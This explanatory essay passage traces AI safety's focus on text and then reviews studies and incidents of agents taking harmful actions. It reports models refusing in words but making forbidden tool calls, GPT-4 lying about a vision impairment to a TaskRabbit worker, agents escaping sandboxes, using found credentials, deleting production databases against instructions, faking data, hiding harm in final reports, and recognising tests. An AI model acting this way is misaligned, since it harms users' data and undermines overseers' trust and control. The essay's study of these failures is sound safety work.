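Some prompts are surely riskier than others, so the average is higher. Either way, it was far too high for a product. For GPT-2, blocking a list of bad words only reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%.

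Other developers adopted the test. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on one of its large models, used 10,000 of the prompts and the same scoring service, Perspective. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, also used Perspective despite newer detectors, because researchers had studied its weaknesses thoroughly. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) described having a model continue a prompt and then scoring the result with Perspective as "the standard protocol".

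The standard was unreliable. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and when researchers ran Gehman and colleagues' prompts through a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97.

Some developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data and then to grade the finished model. Grading would miss the errors Perspective had made in filtering, much as two identical safety controllers on a robot would share a programming mistake. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

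### Teaching a model to refuse

Scoring a model's text shows how often it writes something bad but doesn't teach it to write better. The usual method for teaching it came out of the research on action. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including several who also worked on *Concrete Problems* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which movement they preferred. Leike and colleagues hoped that learning rewards from people this way could teach an agent that disabling its off switch was bad.

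In 2019 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, using passages of text instead of the clips. By 2022 it was using the method to train models to follow instructions, and ChatGPT, released that November, was trained the same way.

Here is how it can teach a model to refuse. Suppose that a user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account. The model writes two replies. Reply A explains how to guess the password, and reply B declines and suggests talking to the neighbor. A person who has read the company's guidelines picks B. From many such choices, a second program, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number *r*, so that:

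probability that people prefer B to A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rB − rA))

If B gets 2 and A gets −1, the predicted probability is about 95%. The language model then writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing. This process doesn't involve an email account, so it doesn't test what the model would do if it could open one.

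Anthropic, which Amodei, Olah and others founded in 2021, gave this kind of training a memorable aim that year, which was to make an assistant "helpful, honest and harmless". The words could apply to any kind of behavior, but the system was a chat assistant, and the people who judged it compared replies.

Developers also hired people to attack their models, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic published a collection of nearly 39,000 such attacks in 2022, and DeepMind used one language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from another. In both cases, the attack succeeded if the model wrote something harmful. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites several of these projects as evidence that developers overwhelmingly train and test safety on text, and treats the effect of that training on tool calls as a separate question.

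Training didn't catch everything, so companies added content filters. *Legilimens* (2024) describes refusal training and filters as the two usual safety mechanisms for LLMs. OpenAI's moderation service, free to programmers since 2022, had 13 categories by 2026. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is itself a language model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and Overdorf, 2026) explains that Llama Guard takes a list of hazards as part of its input and labels text "safe" or "unsafe". Operators can update the filter by rewriting this list.

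Such a list is called a hazard taxonomy, and it typically includes violent crime, hate and self-harm. A 2024 taxonomy for Llama Guard also included the abuse of code interpreters, tools that run programs for a model. So a taxonomy can cover actions, but a classifier that reads the conversation still has to predict what the program will do.

Although the filters came from platform moderation, they aren't necessarily good at it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky. It did worse on all four sets of posts than the general-purpose model Meta had built it from. Meta had trained Llama Guard 4 on one fixed list of hazards, and describing Bluesky's different rules in the prompt wasn't enough to overcome that training.

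### What caused the turn?

The people involved knew the earlier problems with action very well. Amodei was an author of both *Concrete Problems* and the Safety Gym paper, and he also worked on GPT-2. John Schulman, another author of *Concrete Problems*, helped lead the work on ChatGPT. They are unlikely to have forgotten about action, so the explanation has to lie mainly in what they were now building and which methods were available.

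The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could only continue a passage of text, though this doesn't explain why the emphasis on text lasted. Gehman and colleagues designed their test with uses such as autocomplete in mind, and text tests were well established before 2023, when OpenAI added plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. If the models' lack of tools were the only cause, testing should have shifted to actions as soon as they got them, yet only 16 of the 40 agent benchmarks in the survey mentioned earlier evaluate failures at the level of actions.

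Convenience probably helped the emphasis on text to last. Perspective scored text for free, and no free service scored how dangerous an action was. Gehman and colleagues wrote that they relied on Perspective because they had far too much text for people to label. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models, and they argue that each new user gave the next one a reason to choose it too, since researchers wanted results they could compare.

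Some of the labor also came from the content moderation industry. In January 2023 the magazine *Time* reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya also moderated content for Facebook, to label descriptions of violence and abuse for a filter. This doesn't show that the workforce influenced what OpenAI considered a safety problem.

Preference training only partly explains the turn to text. A chatbot's reward model scores only text, but the method doesn't require text, since it began with people comparing videos of moving robots. Preference training spread the focus on words by making "harmless" a property of a reply, but developers had already decided to show text to the people making the comparisons.

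The influence of scandals and the law is harder to assess. Tay was a scandal about words, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over concerns about what people would write with it. But Amodei and colleagues rated speech systems as fairly harmless only three months after Tay, so Tay alone did not redirect the field. The German law applied to social networks, not to companies that built language models, so it affected those companies mainly by increasing demand for tools like Perspective.

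*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats refusals as a form of content moderation and says that company policies on them depend on law, politics, social norms and corporate values. This general description is plausible, but it isn't evidence about why any particular company chose to work on text.

Text is also quick and cheap to test. The GLaM test needed 250,000 continuations. At Perspective's usual response time of a tenth of a second, scoring them one after another would take about seven hours and cost nothing. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues had to build simulated rooms, decide what counted as unsafe in each, and train every agent for at least 10 million steps. Most of that work went into training the agents, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Gridworlds were also cheap, but they didn't become a standard test for products. Low cost seems to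 have mattered mostly in combination with the first explanation, because developers could cheaply test the product they were about to sell.

The last explanation is that text can convey dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. This is a good reason to care about text, but the concern came too late to have caused the shift from actions to text. Perspective scores threats, insults, profanity and attacks on people's identity, and has no category for weapons. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* likewise used "toxicity" to mean hateful, violent and abusive language. By either standard, a polite, accurate recipe for a nerve agent would not have been toxic. Dangerous knowledge became a larger part of safety work as models became more capable, and by then judging text was already an established habit.

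The evidence is strongest for two causes, the product and the ready-made tools. We can only guess how much each of the other causes contributed, because they all moved safety work toward text at about the same time.

### Was text the right thing to work on?

For a chatbot, safety was largely a matter of text, since a program that can only write has no tool calls to limit. The defects in that text were also real. At a toxicity rate of 2.7%, a service that sent a million replies a day would send about 27,000 toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues' prompts weren't typical of what users write, so the real number could have been much lower, but no company would want to release the model to find out.

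This defense justifies the focus on text better than it justifies how safety was measured. A classifier that marks "I am a gay man" as toxic can make a model worse for gay users while improving the model's safety score. The defense also stops applying once a model has tools, and OpenAI's plugins could already book a table or order groceries in 2023.

### The work on action that continued

Some developers were testing for dangerous actions by then. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems*, test early versions of the model. The center found that GPT-4 was not effective at getting money and computing power, copying itself to other machines or avoiding shutdown. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep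 bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

The large developers then began to write frontier safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do if its models become capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three covered models that could act on their own. OpenAI's framework listed hacking and model autonomy alongside weapons and persuasion.

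These are real counterexamples, and they came within a year or so of ChatGPT. But companies used these tests to find out whether a model was capable of something catastrophic, which helped them decide whether to release it and with what protection. That is a different question from the one a robot engineer asks about a particular cell. A model far too weak to copy itself across the internet could still delete the wrong customer's records.

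## Does a model that refuses in words also refrain in action?

It often does, but not reliably. Two 2026 studies measured this, and every model they tested sometimes made a harmful tool call despite refusing in words, either in the same run or when asked for much the same thing in a chat.

The answer wasn't obvious in advance. A tool call is also text, so training a model to refuse harmful requests might also have taught it to avoid harmful calls. But that training had mostly used chat replies, so the model might have learned only to refuse in chat.

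### The first tests of agents

AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models given tools will carry out harmful tasks. It scores separately whether the model refuses and how much of the task it completes. Cartagena and Teixeira write that the models were "surprisingly compliant" and sometimes refused only after using several tools.

Separate scores for refusal and task completion can't show how often a model did both in the same run. If a model refuses in half of its runs and completes the task in half, it may have refused only in the runs where it didn't complete the task, as its developers would hope, or only in the runs where it did.

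In another 2024 study, Kumar and colleagues at Scale AI tested an agent that used GPT-4o to operate a web browser. The agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. But people had rewritten the agent's prompts to get around its training, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference came from the browser.

Robots controlled by language models have had similar trouble. Also in 2024, Robey, Pappas and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They used prompts designed to defeat the models' training to get all three to accept dangerous physical tasks. The tests show what a skilled attacker could do, but they are weak evidence of how such robots behave with ordinary users. A speed limit in the robot's controller would still work after someone had talked the model into a harmful task, but it wouldn't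 stop the robot from secretly filming a person.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models from six developers, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to count the cases in which a model refuses but acts anyway. Each model worked as an assistant in six settings: drug safety, finance, a school, human resources, a law firm and computer infrastructure. It had four or five mock tools that returned invented records.

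Every setting had seven scenarios in which the user wanted something forbidden, such as private patient records. Some users asked plainly, while others claimed false authority or made up an emergency. Two further scenarios were legitimate. The researchers tried each scenario with three system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), two wordings of the request and three levels of monitoring, and ran every combination three times:

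6 models × 6 settings × 9 scenarios × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 17,496 runs

Removing 76 runs with errors left 17,420. The experiment cost about $120 in fees. Testing text used to be much cheaper than testing actions, but with mock tools the difference is now small.

A program scored each run's tool calls and text separately. It scored the tool calls as safe if the model never attempted a forbidden one, and the text as safe if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal details that the researchers had planted in the records. A run with safe text and a forbidden call counted as a "gap".

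The table shows the percentage of runs with a forbidden request in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Even with safety instructions, models refused in words but still attempted the forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. Models attempted forbidden calls in about 1,600 runs in total, and in most of those they didn't refuse at all. The 219 runs would have passed a test that checked only for refusals.

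How often a model attempted a forbidden call despite refusing in words depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted one in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. With safety instructions, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

The program identified refusals crudely, by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". A language model that checked a sample agreed with the program 97% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals the program had missed, so the true number of gaps is probably a little higher than 219. The rules for forbidden calls also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

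A bigger problem is that the program scored the final reply, which came after the tool calls. A model could have looked up the records, noticed that they were private and then declined to pass them on. This is less alarming than a model that refuses and then does what it refused to do, but both get the same score. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the query is a violation either way, because a real database would already have released the records. That's true of private data, though the person the records describe would presumably still prefer that the model not pass them on.

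Claude's high scores are also hard to interpret. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs in which a model used a tool, the share without a forbidden call drops to 24% for Claude and 11–15% for the others. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude did well mainly by avoiding tools rather than by judging requests better.

But making no call may be the right response to a forbidden request, and leaving out the runs without a call removes many of the successes. To settle this, we would need to know how readily Claude used its tools when the request was legitimate. It made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs, but an agent that never used its tools would get the same result.

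### Instructions and blocks

The safety instructions were a few sentences long and told the model, among other things, to "verify that the requested action is authorized and appropriate for your role" before calling a tool. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety instructions and 16% with the encouragement, a range of 57 percentage points. Claude had the smallest range, at 21 points.

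DeepSeek was the exception. It made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use, because it used tools less overall. For unknown reasons, it made no call in 35% of those runs, compared with 7% under the neutral prompt.

Because of these differences, a company can't safely assume that a test result will hold after it rewrites the system prompt. The differences are also relevant to why a model may refuse in words but still take the action. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model chooses its words and its tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the words. This is plausible, but the processes can't be very separate if a written reminder about privacy improved the tool calls of all six models.

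The researchers also tested a safeguard outside the model. In a third of the runs, a separate program checked each tool call against a list of rules, blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, the program reduced the share of runs in which a model both made a forbidden call and revealed personal data. The reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call didn't change detectably, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

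Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as the lack of a deterrent effect, but their experiment could hardly have found one. A model learned about the block only when the program rejected a call, and by then the run already counted as a forbidden attempt. The better question is whether a model tries again after a rejection. Cartagena and Teixeira mention early signs that some models stop, while others try different tools or report that they finished the blocked task, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

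Some of the models' written reasoning suggests another danger. In one run, Claude correctly identified the user's prompt as manipulation. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could decide whether the user had permission, and it requested four secret credentials. The separate program blocked the requests, which would have succeeded without it.

A keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 failures as cases in which the model identified a risk and acted anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the method is rough, and legal terms such as "privilege" may have inflated the law firm numbers. Still, a company might leave out access controls because it trusts the model to refuse, while the model proceeds on the assumption that they are in place.

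In a different kind of failure, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of private details in its reply but put the real details, including social security numbers, in the tool call. A person reading only the reply would have thought the model was being careful.

### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every run, so their study can't show what happens when a chatbot first gets tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, from October 2026, Gupta and colleagues compared models with and without tools. They wrote each request in three versions: one for an ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one that added pressure, such as a claim to have special access. Half of the 2,304 prompts were harmful and half harmless, so each model faced 384 harmful requests in three versions.

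They tested five models that anyone can download and checked the tool calls against 20 rules. For example, a call was unsafe if it asked for protected health information or left a required approval number blank. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the chat replies were refusals.

Qwen3-14B had the worst result. In chat, it refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75.3%). When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289 (51.9%). A company that had tested Qwen only as a chatbot would have expected it to be safe on all 289.

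The published percentages also allow a comparison that Gupta and colleagues don't make. Qwen made unsafe calls for 54.4% of all 384 requests, or 209. Subtracting the 150 leaves 59 unsafe calls among the 95 requests that it had not refused in chat, or 62%. The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
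|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 of 384 | 150 of 289 (52%) | 59 of 95 (62%) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 of 384 | 48 of 167 (29%) | 88 of 217 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 of 384 | 67 of 292 (23%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 of 384 | 32 of 243 (13%) | 34 of 141 (24%) |
| Command R 7B | 256 of 384 | 25 of 256 (10%) | 18 of 128 (14%) |

All five models made fewer unsafe tool calls for the requests they had refused in chat. Llama's rate was about half as high for those requests, but the difference for Qwen and Command R is small enough that it could be chance. Gupta and colleagues write that text refusal does not predict tool-call safety. This is a fair comparison between models, because Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat and Qwen then made nearly twice as many unsafe calls. But the claim is too strong for individual requests, since unsafe calls were somewhat less likely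 when the model had refused in chat, though not by nearly enough to make a refusal reliable evidence of safety.

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was careful. Every one of those calls was unsafe, and it also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Adding pressure raised the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal in two of the five models, from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral. In the other three, the rate stayed the same or fell slightly. Safety instructions lowered the rate for every model. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%.

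In a few cases, a model's words contradicted its actions within a single reply. When asked for a confidential legal file, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would "not actually execute it", but the same output contained a working call for the file.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the requests differed. The chat versions didn't mention tools, while the others asked the model to use them. A request to "use the patient record tool" may sound more official than a question about a patient, and a model might respond to that wording even without a tool. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool setting itself, but elsewhere they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording.

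The scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because some rules look for words such as "bypass" or "evade" in a tool call, and a model might copy those words from the user's request. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs, but harmless requests are less likely to contain such words. The study also did not execute the calls, so it shows what the models tried to do, not what would have happened.

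### A signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for the harmful chat prompts and again for the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

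The further a new prompt's numbers lie along this direction, the more the model treats it like the harmful ones. Earlier research found that a direction like this controls whether chat models refuse.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools. It also helped predict unsafe calls. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the signal was lower in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. A developer could therefore treat a weak signal as a warning that an unsafe call is more likely.

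The weak signal does not seem to be the whole cause, because restoring it did not reliably make the models safe. The researchers reset the signal in each run with tools to its value in the matching chat. This removed about 36 of Qwen's roughly 150 unsafe calls. Qwen made a safe call instead in about 14 of those cases and no call in the rest. The reset also removed 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's and 34% of Command R's. It removed 90% of Gemma's, but almost always by stopping Gemma from using a tool at all. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time.

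So the signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. Strengthening it beyond its normal level had the same drawback. At the highest setting that still produced readable text, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but its tool use on harmless requests also fell, from 66% to 48%. A milder setting worked better for Mistral, reducing unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless ones. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without making the model much less useful.

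It isn't clear that this direction is a refusal signal in every model. Removing it made Command R refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. The direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may partly represent how harmful a request looks. Llama's results need extra caution because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29% in one experiment and 61% in another.

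### How developers test actions now

Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Gupta and colleagues used fairly small models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have replaced several of those that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. It is also unclear how well results from mock tools apply to real ones. A real database would require a login, which would stop some of the forbidden calls, but real jobs involve long tasks with many more chances to do something wrong.

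Developers' own tests are more recent. Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, covers harmful requests in one chapter and the safety of agents in another. The agent tests cover prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and misuse for hacking. A third chapter, on alignment, includes tests for reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took such actions, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that they were wrong.

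Scores for words and actions don't always rise and fall together, so testing only words can make a model look worse than its actions do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models. But it refused requests to misuse coding tools or control a computer for malicious purposes about as often as those models did, and it had Anthropic's best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

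Many of these tests still begin with a bad request, which the agent should refuse. But an agent can also do harm when the request is innocent and there is nothing to refuse. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains Siren, a test Anthropic built for one such case. The agent gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The researchers deliberately leave a weakness in the sandbox and put something useful outside it, then record whether the agent goes out to get it.

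According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren has 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a second, secure sandbox. The useful item might be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never direct or permit the agent to leave the sandbox. Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification.

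The choice of measure makes a large difference. The newest Claude models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found without justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%. On the stricter measure, Mythos 5 had failed in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures presumably use the middle measure.

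The improvement within five months was large on every measure of use. Anthropic isn't sure what caused it, but suspects that training the models to respect boundaries while they worked on tasks played a part. If so, the improvement would be evidence that developers can train safe action directly instead of hoping it follows from safe speech.

These percentages can't be compared directly with robot failure rates. Performance levels for robots limit dangerous failures per hour of operation, while Siren counts failures per deliberately tempting scenario. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how often real agents encounter such temptations. At a rate of 3.1%, there would be about three improper uses per million tasks if one task in 10,000 involved such a temptation, and 310 if one in 100 did.

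Simple instructions helped here too. When the system prompt described the sandbox and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an "auto mode", which checks each command before it runs. With all three measures, five of the six models had no unjustified uses, and Mythos 5 had them in 0.1% of scenarios. This is encouraging, but if a model went through 1,700 scenarios once each without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 570 (at 95% confidence). It could be higher still, because many scenarios share a sandbox and so aren't independent.

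The range of tests is growing. The table of contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the latest system card, includes impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and a test of whether the model will publish harmful content in public software repositories.

A model may also behave better in a test because it has recognized the test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates and didn't always say so. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

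Anthropic therefore also monitors how its own staff use the models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some of what the company has found in tests and daily work. Through this monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, usually to finish a task a user had requested. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which could still be almost 100 in every million.

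## What do accidents with software agents look like?

In the best-documented accidents of 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted something valuable while doing an ordinary job. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it for anything a chatbot should refuse.

### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a program, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reported, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database.

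Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the reported cause was that the agent's development work and the live application shared a database. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data.

The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to roll an application back. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the rollback restored the data. By Lemkin's account, the agent also faked data.

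### Cleaning up duplicates

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In late February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. He decided to put it on the same infrastructure as the courses to save money and trouble, although Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware.

The agent used Terraform, a tool that can build or remove a whole set of servers and databases. Terraform records what it manages in a state file. Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent was trying to remove duplicates, but it ran `terraform destroy` with an out-of-date state file. The command deleted the live site, its database and the automatic backups.

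Grigorev noticed the same night. According to his timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he paid Amazon for faster support at about midnight, and half an hour later Amazon confirmed that it still had a copy. The database was back at about 10 p.m. the next day, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. While he waited, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, a setting that would have made Amazon reject the command. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes.

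### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 an agent from the company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent had not been given access to delete the database for its task. The founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's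 chief executive.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails as customers arrived to collect their cars. Railway eventually recovered the database from its own backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens with narrower access existed, but conceded that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

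More importantly, they agree that a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, that API deletions were permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS accident. Had the delay applied earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion.

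### An inbox and a wallet

Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. Instead, it deleted more than 200. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Wang et al., 2026) repeats as fact Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction to wait when it summarized their long conversation. The explanation is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. Whatever the cause, an email program that required her approval for each deletion would have stopped the agent.

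In February 2026, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent a large sum to a stranger who had posted a sad story on X. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a token amount in the wrong unit. The gift was worth $250,000 according to one news report they cite and $442,000 according to another.

### Harmful text and unreliable confessions

A content filter would have had nothing to block in these five cases. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents in which agents did real harm, and 62 had no attacker. Only two involved prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in what the agent reads. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injection. The true share of attacks may be higher than the 72 incidents suggest, because a thief who copies data tries to stay unnoticed, whereas a missing database is hard to overlook.

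After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession. The explanation fits the known facts, but a language model can write a plausible one from the conversation record whether or not it describes what produced the earlier command. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and 18 of 49 runs of GPT-5.6-luna (37%).

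An experiment is better evidence of cause. Wang and colleagues had AI agents build 108 offline copies of reported incidents, nearly all of them with a control version that was meant to differ only in the hazard that the report blamed. The effect of the hazard is then:

effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In the copy of the Replit incident, running the program's tests erased records in the live database, while in the control the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the live records in about half of their runs, and in none of the 15 control runs. This is evidence that the shared database was a cause, but it doesn't establish what Replit's own agent did that day. Across all the copies, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% without it.

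The paper's figure of 89% of incidents reproduced is generous. An incident counted as reproduced if any model caused harm in a single run, and the figure includes 39 copies that produced harm only with older models or in later rounds of testing, some of them after the copy was changed. In the main runs with the five current models, 57 of the 108 incidents (53%) were reproduced. The `terraform destroy` accident was among those that were hard to reproduce. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each avoided it in all three runs, perhaps because the models have improved or because the copy lacked the conversation that preceded the command.

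The runs also suggest why agents go ahead with harmful actions. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful runs. In 64 of them, the agent had already seen output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of empty files standing in for real ones. The agent did not mention the hazard before acting in any of the 164 runs.

### How the pattern resembles robot accidents

Many robot deaths happened while somebody was repairing or adjusting the machine, and two of these agents were doing similar work. Grigorev's agent was moving a website and cleaning up after a mistake, and PocketOS's was dealing with a fault. But this resemblance may not mean much, because coding agents do little besides change and repair software.

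The bypassed guards are more informative. The operator who died at the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984 either climbed the safety rail or walked through a gap in it. Railway's 48-hour delay, like the plant's interlocked gate, guarded only one route. It applied to deletions made through the website but not to those made through the API. The Michigan operator had entered the machine's area, however, while the software agent at PocketOS acted outside the area meant for it.

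Other agents have used credentials that nobody had given them, as PocketOS's agent did. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models restricted database accounts and left an administrator's login in one of the tables. Agents used the login in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the login.

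Robots have injured people by restarting when a signal arrived, and something similar seems to have happened in Yue's inbox. The agent should have been waiting for her, but by her account it resumed because a summary had left out an instruction. Crane describes a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

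The accidents resemble each other most in what people assumed was safe. The operator in Michigan apparently thought the space behind the robot was safe. Crane thought of his token as a tool for managing domains, because that was all he used it for. In OSHA's terms for robot cells, domains were the token's operating space, but its maximum space was the whole account. Lemkin relied on a code freeze, which was an instruction to the agent and didn't block anything.

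### Where the pattern differs

A robot injures people within its reach, but the people stranded at car rental counters were nowhere near the agent. Keeping people away from the machine would not have protected them.

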